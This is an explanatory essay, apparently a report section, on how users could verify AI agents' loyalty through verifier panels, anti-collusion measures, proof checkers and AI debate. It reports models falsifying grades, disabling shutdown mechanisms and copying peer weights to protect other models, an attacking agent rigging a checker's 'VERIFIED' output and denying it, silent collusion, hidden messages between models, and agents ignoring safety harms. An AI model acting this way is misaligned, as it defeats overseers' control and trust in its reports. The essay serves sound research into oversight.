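Adding verifiers cannot bring the miss rate below 5%, or her expected loss below $5 a year. Going from five verifiers to nine saves her 23 cents, while halving the chance of common control saves $2.50. If the verifiers' errors are also as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, they miss about 9% of disloyal agents and her expected loss is about $9 a year.

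Adding one verifier that the controlling interest can't influence would help far more than adding nine more that it can. Under common control, disloyal agents would then get through only if this verifier also missed them. That would happen 5% × 30% = 1.5% of the time, so Mara's expected loss would fall to about $1.50. This again depends on the one-alarm rule, because the nine captured verifiers would win a majority vote.

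So Mara should find out who owns and pays each verifier before she compares their accuracy. An accountant can trace much of this, as with suppliers' commissions.

Captured verifiers that passed every agent would also be detectable. If one agent in ten were disloyal, honest verifiers would pass 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so such a run would raise the probability of common control from 5% to about 91%. But a careful supplier that controlled the verifiers would have them fail some of its rivals' agents and pass all of its own. Honest verifiers could produce the same record if that supplier's agents were all loyal. To tell the two cases apart, a tester would have to plant disloyal agents that appeared to come from the favoured supplier.

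### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

Even verifiers with separate owners might cooperate against Mara if they are AI systems with goals of their own. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can prevent this even when the systems are far more capable than people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of AI systems without trusting any one of them, provided that colluding would be a losing strategy. He lists conditions that make collusion easier and, for each, an opposite condition that disrupts it. The last column applies these conditions to Mara through examples.

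| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Nine verifiers instead of two |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | A single alarm rejects the agent |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Verifiers from several developers, some of which earn more by finding faults |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Each verifier reports only to Mara |
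| Repeated dealings in view of each other | Single decisions that others can't easily observe | Verifiers keep no memory of earlier cases |
| Everyone knows the situation | Participants lack strategic information | No verifier knows which others Mara has hired |

Drexler argues that engineers have good reasons to choose the disruptive conditions anyway. For example, varied critics catch more bad answers, and a fixed model that handles each problem afresh gives more stable results.

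A disloyal agent's chance of getting past its verifiers depends heavily on how many of them must raise an alarm to catch it. Suppose nine verifiers all know that an agent is disloyal, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. Under majority rule, the agent needs only five of them to keep quiet, which happens 98% of the time. If one alarm is enough, all nine must keep quiet, which happens about 13% of the time. With 25 verifiers under the same one-alarm rule, the agent's chance falls below 0.4%.

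### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, rejected this argument when Drexler put forward an earlier version. He thought it arrogant to assume that people could stop 20 systems much smarter than themselves from cooperating if all the systems would do better by it. The systems might use a strategy the designers had never considered.

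The systems might not need to communicate. Each could predict how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People could not join the arrangement because they can't predict the systems well enough. The systems also wouldn't need the same goals. Two systems with different goals could both prefer tossing a coin for control of the future to letting people switch them off. Yudkowsky thought that only almost exactly opposite goals would rule out such a deal, and he doubted that anyone could reliably build systems with such goals using present methods.

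This challenges the assumption, in the example of the silent verifiers, that they decide separately. If all nine reason the same way, they all stay silent together 80% of the time, and 25 such verifiers would do the same.

Drexler replied that Yudkowsky was assuming intelligence always takes the form of a unified agent with lasting goals. A system can perform a task at a superhuman level without having any aim beyond it. He noted that language models trained to predict text can imitate agents without being agents themselves. A verifier with no stake in what happens after its verdict gains nothing from a deal.

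He also pointed out that a single arrangement that prevents collusion would refute the claim he was answering, that very capable systems will always collude, even if other arrangements fail. Yudkowsky agreed that a formal proof of inevitable collusion was unlikely, because possible minds vary so widely, and that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate. He cared more about which systems developers would produce with current training methods. Mara's position is closer to Yudkowsky's here, because knowing that some panel would resist collusion doesn't help her unless she can tell that hers would.

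Yudkowsky also thought it would be safer to build one system that works only on an engineering problem than several systems that spy on each other, because the spies have to be good at reasoning about deception and other minds. This worry applies to loyalty verifiers, which need those skills because their job is to look for hidden motives.

A middle view is that a carefully designed large ensemble might resist collusion, while two very capable systems in an unrestricted contest would almost certainly cooperate. This is consistent with Drexler's list, because two contestants who can see each other's every move meet several of the conditions that help collusion. If this view is right, a user could not make a pair of verifiers safe just by telling them to disagree.

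### What would settle the dispute

Drexler's argument works only if designers can enforce the separation, the verifiers differ enough not to reach the same decision by the same route, and whoever sets up the panel wants it to work. Yudkowsky's argument requires verifiers that care about something beyond the current case and can predict each other accurately without communicating.

Some evidence favours each side. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulations in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that cooperation doesn't require a conversation, although the programs interacted repeatedly, which is one of Drexler's conditions for collusion. The same review cites an experiment by Keppo and colleagues in which having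 more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models, as Drexler would expect. It also cites work showing that language models can hide messages to each other in ordinary text, so cutting off communication may be harder than it looks.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents meant to work independently on a difficult test, but about 1,200 of them found one another and organised themselves into a hierarchy. The episode does not refute Drexler, because these agents had a common task and found a way to communicate. But OpenAI had intended the agents to be separate, so his premise that designers can enforce separation looks harder to meet. Agents that organise themselves are also hard to describe as mere text predictors.

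To test this directly, researchers could have AI verifiers judge planted disloyal agents. In half the trials, they would give the verifiers a shared reason to pass the agents, such as the prospect of more work for every verifier. They would also vary the number of verifiers, which developers made them, and whether they could communicate or remember earlier cases. If the shared reason led verifiers to miss more of the same agents only when they could communicate, that would suggest Drexler's conditions work. If it did so even when the verifiers were fully separated, and more often in newer models, that would support Yudkowsky's prediction. A good result would still be weak evidence about far more capable verifiers, particularly if they could recognise the test.

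### Models that protect other models

An AI verifier may also favour the agent it checks without any deal between them. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown when nobody had asked them to. All eight models tested did so to some extent: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

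In each scenario a "critic" model worked for a fictional company and learned from files or a memory summary how well it had previously worked with a second model, its peer. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by a separate team, outlines the six tasks:

- The critic graded the peer's financial results, which were bad enough to trigger a shutdown.
- It marked 20 of the peer's answers, which the experimenters had designed to fall below the pass mark.
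- It did the same marking with access to a settings file that could disable the shutdown.
- It did the marking both with and without apparent monitoring, to see whether it was honest only when watched.
- It moved recent files off a server that was about to close, under a rule that excluded the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- It deleted files from such a server to free space, with the peer's weights stored there.

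Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported results from an earlier version of the study. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. These rates are for tampering and copying files, so they don't show how often a critic would issue a false certificate.

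But some critics did falsify their marking. Gemini 3 Pro marked wrong answers as correct and gave elaborate technical justifications, after writing in its private notes that this would lift the peer above the shutdown threshold. A reader of the final report would have seen a passing score with plausible reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a shutdown and said that the peer deserved an appeal. A user could at least notice a refusal and use another verifier.

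The replication covered five of the models. It found the same general pattern, including more protection for peers with a better history, but the size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, their results also changed, possibly because Google had updated the model.

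The replicators also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI. Potter and colleagues had suggested that the bias could come from "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or from something like solidarity among AIs (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). The replication makes solidarity less likely. For Mara, the bias matters more than its cause. A reluctance to harm anyone could make a verifier lenient towards a supplier's staff as well as its software.

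Kahn also describes research by Google DeepMind that gives reason for caution about such experiments. The researchers found that models in earlier tests had schemed to save themselves largely because the prompts stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without that language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, said her team's prompts contained no such language.

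Shutdown scenarios still differ considerably from loyalty checks. If a verifier tells Mara that her agent favours certain insurers, she will probably switch to another agent, and nobody will delete the old one. The verifier would also usually have no history with the agent, although the critics were somewhat protective even of peers they had worked with badly. Loyalty checks would be more like the shutdown scenarios if a regulator withdrew every agent that failed, because a verdict could then end an agent's existence.

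The critics in the study favoured their peers without any agreement and received nothing in return, a possibility that the dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky leaves out. Keeping critics and peers apart would therefore not have stopped the favouritism. Choosing verifiers from different companies may not remove it either, because models from several companies behaved this way. Suppose that reluctance makes each of Mara's nine verifiers suppress half the alarms it would otherwise raise. Together they still catch about 98% of disloyal agents if they do this on different cases, but only half if the same cases make all nine reluctant.

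*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing model names from everything an AI supervisor sees. The critics protected humans too, so it would make sense to hide the consequences as well. One verifier could report whether an agent's advice changed when a sponsor paid, without knowing what would happen to agents that failed, and someone else could decide what to do.

### Leaving the check to someone else

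Even without collusion or favouritism, AI systems can neglect a check because each has a narrower job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than about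 five for two less capable models.

Greater capability did not always make teams worse. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

Transcripts of the sepsis task suggested why the teams did badly. Programmers who were each responsible for one component were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it removed 84% of the gap. But for the news recommender, these behaviours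 consistently explained part of the gap with only one of the models.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't solve the problem either. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models.

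Naming one agent as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, worked considerably better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document of safety requirements for the whole system, which the manager wrote before work began. In a separate test with consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics scores of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above the single agent's score.

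These teams consisted entirely of Claude models, and they were building things together, whereas verifiers would be judging someone else's work. But a similar problem could easily arise among verifiers. One might read the insurance policies and another test the agent's answers, with neither checking whether the insurer pays the supplier.

Verifiers assigned the same job may also neglect it, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a proper inspection costs a verifier $100, and each verifier can expect to lose $1,000 in reputation if nobody inspects. A single verifier will always inspect. With several, each can save $100 by relying on the others, and skipping has the same expected cost as inspecting when there is a 10% chance that all the others skip. Two verifiers will then each skip the inspection 10% of the time. Nine will each skip it 75% of the time, and nobody will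 inspect in 7.5% of cases.

If an inspection misses 30% of disloyal agents, two verifiers together miss about 14%, but nine miss about 18%. Mara would pay for seven more verifiers and get a worse result. Naming one verifier as responsible changes this, because that verifier can no longer rely on the others to inspect. Paying each verifier for the planted agents it catches itself also changes this, because it would give all nine a reason to inspect.

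Some remedies for neglect make other failures more likely. A permanent lead is an obvious target for a supplier that wants to capture the panel, and a group chat gives the verifiers a place to collude. Mara could reduce the risk of capture by choosing a new lead at random for each agent. Every verifier could still raise an alarm, so a captured lead could neglect its own inspection but could not overrule the others.

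### What cartel investigators do, and who would do it for AI

Governments have long broken up secret agreements between companies. Idowu and colleagues review the methods used and suggest how to adapt them to AI agents.

Leniency is among the most important measures against cartels. The first member to confess escapes punishment, so every member has to worry that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by confessing first, while the European Commission fined other manufacturers in the same case €2.93 billion.

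A similar offer could make it expensive to bribe Mara's verifiers. Suppose a fund promises immunity and $100,000 to the first verifier that proves a supplier is paying for silence. If one alarm is enough to reject an agent, the supplier must pay all nine verifiers more than $100,000 each, or over $900,000 in total, while the fund pays at most one reward. But a supplier that gains $10 a year from steering each of a million users makes $10 million a year and could easily afford the bribes. The reward would have to exceed about $1.1 million before the bribes cost more than a year's gains.

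It makes more sense to offer this deal to the companies that run verifiers than to the AI systems. A company can lose money and its licence. As Idowu and colleagues point out, a developer can easily copy or reset a model, which weakens any threat of future punishment. A model may also have learned to cooperate without representing this as collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess. Other agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

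Rotation and random audits need no confession. Auctioneers make collusion harder by having bidders submit sealed offers, and the same idea would suit verifiers' verdicts. For AI verifiers, the measures might look like this:

| Measure | How it would work | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | The first company to prove a payoff keeps its licence and receives a reward | Money, legal authority and the ability to check the evidence |
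| Rotation | A lottery assigns verifiers to each agent | A large enough pool and a fair draw |
| Sealed verdicts | No verifier sees another's verdict before submitting its own | A secure place to hold the verdicts |
| Random audits | Investigators replay a sample of cases with communication cut off | Complete records and technical skill |

Idowu and colleagues stress that models with similar training may act alike without coordinating, and the audits would help with this problem. If nine verifiers miss the same disloyal agent even when they can't communicate, they may share a blind spot, and Mara needs different verifiers. If they miss it only when they can communicate, they are probably colluding. But Yudkowsky expects systems to coordinate silently by predicting one another, and the replay can't detect this because it would look just like a shared blind spot.

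Many of the proposals in the review assume that the platform hosting the agents will watch for collusion and punish it, but Mara's supplier may own that platform. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating oversight from operation, so that the people who improve an agent's performance don't also control how the system detects collusion. Loyalty checks would need further separation, with the lottery, the reward fund and the audits all run outside the supplier. The agency that licenses verifiers is the most natural candidate to run them, since it could also grant immunity. A consumer organisation could run the lottery and hold the sealed verdicts, but would struggle to obtain complete records without legal powers.

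However capable the verifiers become, anyone will still be able to watch a public lottery or confirm that nobody opened a sealed verdict early. Recognising a hidden message between two systems, or judging whether one system's confession about another is true, will probably get harder as the systems improve. For this, the operator may need AI tools that don't come from the companies it is investigating. If one interest controlled both the verifiers and the operator, the lottery could only choose among captured verifiers, and Mara's expected loss could not fall below the floor set by that common control.

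## Proofs and small checkers

Mara would not need to trust a verifier if its answers came with evidence that anyone could check by following simple rules. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. Suppose her agent reports that a particular insurer has no home policy to suit her, given these conditions:

1. The insurer requires every customer to take flood cover, theft cover or both.
2. Anyone who takes theft cover must also take flood cover.
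3. Anyone who takes flood cover must also take theft cover.
4. Mara cannot afford both.

If a suitable policy existed, the agent could just show it to her. To prove that none exists, it can give her a certificate with two steps. She would have to take flood cover, because without it condition 1 requires theft cover and condition 2 forbids theft cover alone. But if she takes flood cover, condition 3 requires theft cover as well, and condition 4 rules that out. (This is an everyday version of an example from Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.)

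With only two kinds of cover, Mara could try all four combinations herself. With 100 optional extras there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and finding a certificate might take a very capable solver. Checking the certificate would still mean following its steps one by one. There might be millions of them, so Mara would use a program, but it can be short and public because it doesn't have to search.

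The checker rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones, whoever wrote it, so the solver's capability does not matter. Mehlhorn points out in *Certifying Algorithms* that users need not understand the solver, and that its owner can keep it secret and publish only the checker. A supplier could therefore prove some things about its agent's work without revealing how the agent works.

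### Checkers built by AI agents

An AI may well write the checker itself. Philipp had AI agents, almost all running on Claude Opus 5.5, build a set of checkers under rules that assumed the agents might make mistakes or cheat. The agents wrote all the code and proofs. The only human review was of the specifications, which state exactly what each checker must guarantee. One specification, for example, requires that the checker accept a certificate only if the problem has no solution.

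For most types of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They wrote a specification and a proof in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, and used it to generate a slow checker. They then wrote a faster one and verified it with Verus, a tool that relies on the solver z3. The agents modified z3 to supply certificates for its answers. The checkers accepted all 3,726 of these certificates, including those Verus had used to verify the fast checkers. A checker that does not depend on Verus also accepted every certificate, which avoids the circularity of relying only on the fast checkers to check their own verification.

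The project also exposed errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker would accept an empty argument as proof that a solvable problem had no solution.

An agent can pass a check by weakening the specification until it requires almost nothing. Philipp therefore froze each specification after review, and software blocked the agents working on the code from editing it. The agents could still report that a specification was unworkable.

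Philipp tested these defences by planting faults, and the verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The surrounding software stopped agents from changing a frozen file with editing tools, but not with ordinary shell commands. One attacking agent changed the code that prints the verdict, so that the checker could print "VERIFIED" after rejecting a proof, and then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp fixed the six gaps the tests revealed, but the guards still run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them.

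Users of these checkers must still trust several things:

- Isabelle's kernel, the small core that checks each step of a proof.
- The compilers that turn code into machine instructions, and the part of Verus that translates programs into logic.
- A few parsers, which read the input files, and the code that prints the verdicts.
- The specifications, and the tools that protect them.

The specifications come to about 5,100 lines, far less for a person to read than the roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust the agents wrote. But a mistake in the specifications can make the proofs useless. One specification requires only that the checker never accept a false certificate. A checker would still satisfy it if it secretly rejected valid certificates from a rival supplier or sent Mara's data to somebody else.

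### Bugs that a capable solver can exploit

The solver's capability matters again if the checker has a bug. Lean, another program for checking proofs, had several such bugs in 2026. In July a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the "disproof" exploited a fault in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed an hour after receiving a report.

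A second checker helps, but a solver can look for bugs in both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof could exploit the July bug together with an unrelated bug in an independent checker called nanoda. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to prove a false statement, all found by OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of the bogus proofs.

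Keeping the trusted code small is important. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted even though its kernel was sound. The proof also relied on Lean's compiler, and a text-handling function had a fault.

A faulty checker is easy to replace, unlike a captured regulator, and anyone can then recheck the old certificates, but someone has to find the fault first. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether AI systems trained to prove theorems will learn to exploit faults in the checker. One bettor says they will, arguing that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat.

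### Does every supervisor need to be a general AI?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that mathematics makes the regress of trust inescapable for general AI. The argument starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

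To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any given shopping agent would ever overspend. For any program M, we could build an agent that runs M and then overspends. This agent overspends if and only if M finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

Gumbau Mezquita applies this to supervisors. A supervisor weaker than the AI can inspect only part of its behaviour, so the AI can misbehave where the supervisor isn't looking. A supervisor able to deal with everything the AI might do must itself be a general AI, so the same theorem applies to it. Adding a third AI to supervise the second only repeats the problem. In the formal version, no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

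The theorem correctly rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It does not rule out a proof about a particular program, as Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, so it does not show that Mara's chain of verifiers can never end. Engineers can design a program to be easy to prove safe, and a regulator can refuse to approve any program that comes without a proof. Some safe programs would be refused, but Mara would not need to use them. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can in principle be certified, although the work may be impossibly long in the worst case.

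The supervisor also does not have to be a general AI. The weak supervisors in Gumbau Mezquita's argument fail because they judge a system by a limited sample of its behaviour. A proof checker instead examines a proof about the system's code, and one proof can cover every possible run. Each check also ends within a predictable number of steps, and the checker does not need to modify itself. The chain of supervisors can therefore end at a checker much less capable than the agent.

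### Proving that an agent cannot overspend

Large language models are not designed to be easy to prove things about. It makes more sense to prove something about a small program that controls the agent's access to Mara's money. Let L be her monthly limit and S the amount she has spent so far this month. When the agent asks to pay an amount p, the payment program allows it only if

S + p ≤ L,

and then adds p to S.

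S starts the month at zero, which is within the limit. The program allows no payment that would take S above L, so S stays within the limit however many payments the agent requests. Kang and Kim describe this general method, in which a finite proof covers infinitely many runs by showing that a property holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

The proof does not cover the agent. It would still hold if her supplier replaced the agent with a far more capable one, or if the agent modified itself, as long as neither could alter the payment program.

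Kang and Kim list four assumptions that such a proof depends on. The checker must accept only valid proofs, and the mathematical theory behind those proofs must be free of contradictions. The formal definition of a violation must match what people mean by one, and the real system must behave like its mathematical model.

Assuming that the theory has no contradictions also leads to a regress. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory might prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. Still, this assumption is a much safer place to stop than an untested verifier, because everyone who uses the theory relies on it and logicians have studied it for a century.

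A more practical worry is that the model may not match the real system. Suppose Mara's limit is $500, she has spent $300, and her agent sends two requests for $150 at the same moment. If the payment program checks both before recording either, it will allow both, and she will have spent $600. The proof assumed that requests arrive one at a time. It also wouldn't protect her if the agent could pay with a card saved on a shop's website.

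A post on kirancodes.me describes tests of a file-compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. The tests found one bug in the software that runs Lean programs and another in behaviour that the specification did not cover.

### What can be specified about loyalty

A program can enforce a spending limit because a payment breaks it at a definite moment. Other parts of an agent's loyalty are harder to write down.

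| Requirement | Can a program check it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never pays above the limit Mara set | Yes, if every payment goes through the program | Poor purchases within the limit |
| Chooses the cheapest policy on a list that meets her written conditions | Yes, with a certificate that nothing cheaper on the list qualifies | Missing policies or conditions |
| Ranks policies without using data on commissions | Yes, if the ranking program is simple enough to analyse | A bias that the supplier built in earlier |
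| Has a supplier that receives no commissions | No, someone has to inspect financial records | Hidden payments |
| Chose the best loan for her | No | – |

The second requirement would be useful to Mara, and Philipp's checkers already handle certificates that an answer is the best available under fixed rules. But a certificate cannot show that the list of quotes is complete. Kang and Kim note that no purely mathematical check can settle facts about the world. Insurers could digitally sign their quotes so that the agent couldn't alter them, but Mara still wouldn't know about a quote the agent never requested.

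The best loan for Mara depends on how secure her job is, whether she expects to move and how much a changing interest rate would worry her. She could replace "best" with a precise rule, such as the lowest total repayment if she pays on time. A disloyal agent could then pick a loan that satisfies the rule but has a ruinous penalty for a late payment. She could add a rule about penalties, but she would need to understand loans as well as the agent does to anticipate every trick.

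People who use proofs professionally also get specifications wrong. John D. Cook's *Automation and Validation* describes software for preventing mid-air collisions whose proof of correctness covered only objects flying at a constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. AI systems can exploit such gaps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a project in which a shortcut in a definition led Lean to accept 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof.

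Mara could ask an expert or another AI to write the specification, but then she would need a reason to trust its author. This is still better than trusting a verifier's private judgement. A consumer organisation could publish one specification for millions of users, and rival suppliers, academics and journalists could look for loopholes before anyone relied on it.

How much this would save Mara depends on how her agent is disloyal. Suppose $400 of the $1,000 she would lose each year comes from breaking rules she could write down, such as "buy the cheapest policy on this list that meets my conditions". The other $600 comes from options the agent doesn't mention and from advice that is subtly bad for her. If proofs prevented all the rule-breaking, her expected loss would fall from $100 to $60 a year.

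That saving should last as agents become more capable, if people keep the checkers free of exploitable bugs. AI will also make proofs cheaper to produce, so more rules will be worth enforcing this way. But better proofs cannot reduce the remaining $60 until someone can state precisely what the agent should have done. Where no one can, Mara has to rely on somebody's judgement, although rival auditors may be able to narrow some disputes to a single step that a program can check.

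## Auditors who compete to expose each other

Mara could hire two auditors to argue about a choice her agent made. One would earn a fee for showing the agent served her badly, the other for showing it served her well. She would then have to judge only the point they disagree on. If one says a cheaper policy met all her conditions and the other says that policy excluded flood damage, she can read the flood clause.

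In a contest, each auditor gains by proving the other wrong, so each has a reason to read the other's report closely and tell Mara what it leaves out. This differs from a panel, where each member reports a verdict and Mara counts the alarms. The referee who settles the auditors' dispute could be Mara, a court, a program or another AI system.

### What opposed interests can reveal

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who want to sway her. The parties know the facts and can hide them, but cannot lie about them. The main condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica restate it, is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it is. If so, all the facts come out, even if the decision-maker knows little about the subject.

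If Mara's agent is loyal, her supplier wants her to know, and if it is disloyal, a rival supplier hoping for her business wants her to know that. But if every supplier takes commissions from insurers, none of them wants her to ask about commissions. She would need an auditor that earns money by exposing disloyalty and doesn't sell agents itself.

When interests are less opposed, Mara also has to be sceptical and assume the worst if her supplier could show her its contracts but doesn't. A supplier with a 1% commission would then disclose it to avoid being mistaken for one that takes 5%. Scepticism works only if Mara knows which contracts to ask about, whereas a rival could tell her about one she had never heard of.

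The assumption that nobody can lie is harder to satisfy. An AI auditor could invent a convincing record, so the argument covers only facts that the referee can confirm, such as a bank transfer.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why one impartial auditor can cost Mara more than two partisan ones when she can pay only according to what she decides. Suppose she is deciding whether to give her agent more control over her money, less, or the same. An auditor can search for reasons to give it more and for reasons to give it less. Each search costs $100 and succeeds 40% of the time. If both succeed, the reasons cancel out and she changes nothing.

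She can't offer a fee for leaving things unchanged, because an auditor who did no work would collect it. So she pays only when the evidence leads to a change. A single auditor produces a change 40% of the time with one search and only 48% of the time with both, because the second search often cancels the first. The fee has to be $1,250 to make both searches worthwhile, and the auditor then earns $600 on average for $200 of work.

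With two advocates, each earns a fee only if the decision goes their way, which happens 24% of the time. At those odds, a fee of about $417 covers the cost of a search, so Mara pays $200 on average for the two searches. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no fee would persuade a single auditor to do both searches.

The auditors should also see each other's reports. Sealed verdicts suit a panel, but an auditor can't rebut a report it hasn't seen. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) found that publicly consulting agents with opposed interests, one after another, is the only minimal arrangement that is both robust to collusion and efficient, meaning that everyone does as well as if all the facts were known.

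### Halving a dispute until anyone can settle it

A contest over a calculation can work with a referee who has almost no skill. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) considered a weak client who asks several powerful servers to run the same program. The client can always find the right answer if at least one server is honest.

Suppose Mara wants to know what a policy would cost her on average across thousands of possible futures, with different fires, floods and price rises. The calculation takes 1,048,576 steps. Two auditors use the same program and data, but one reports $812 a year and the other $1,140.

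The referee asks both for the state of the calculation at the halfway point, meaning everything in the computer's memory at that moment. If their answers match, they must have diverged in the second half. If not, they had already diverged in the first half. The referee then does the same with the half that remains in dispute. If the dishonest auditor cheated at step 700,000, the search goes like this:

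| Question | Step the referee asks about | Do the auditors agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 65,536 |
| 10 | 699,392 | Yes | 1,024 |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 1 |

After 20 questions, the auditors agree about the state after step 699,999 but disagree about the state after step 700,000. Step 700,000 might just add two numbers, in which case the referee adds them and sees which auditor is wrong.

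An honest auditor cannot lose, because every state it reports is correct. Once its opponent has accepted the state before the disputed step, the opponent's result for that step must be wrong. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one question, so a calculation of a billion steps would take about 30 questions.

Sending the whole memory each time would be impractical, so the auditors send a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice nobody can reproduce from different contents. This also stops an auditor from later changing its claim about what the memory contained.

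A supplier might try to exhaust an honest auditor by sending in hundreds of dishonest ones. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a knockout format that prevents this. The number of matches the honest auditor plays grows only logarithmically with the number of entrants, so it would play about ten matches if there were a thousand opponents.

But at least one auditor has to be honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of their wrong answers, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde*. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for the referee to settle.

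Arun and colleagues adapted the method to AI models. Their referee finds the training step at which two companies' results diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so honest companies could get different results. Fixing the order solves this but adds around 60% to the work of running or training a small Llama model. The whole scheme takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, while a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much.

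Mara could use such a contest to check that her supplier used its published model, and not another, to answer her insurance question. She would still not know whether the published model was loyal. If it had learned in training to favour certain insurers, every honest auditor who ran it would get the same biased recommendation.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) applies competition to that harder problem by having two rival provers help a weak learner assess models it cannot look inside. It too assumes one of the provers is honest.

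### From calculations to arguments

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, which extends the idea to questions that no program can settle. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who won. The proposal assumes that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one. Irving and his colleagues proved that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited computing power can settle problems far too complex to solve alone.

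*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a long piece of software and a rival that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer challenges one line of the trace, which relies on a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company uses a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the software.

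This fails if the dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones. Suppose the supplier's auditor defends a loan with 100 claims about future interest rates, house prices and Mara's career, and one of them is false. Her own auditor may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which claim is false. If it has to challenge one at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose on its own in early experiments with human debaters.

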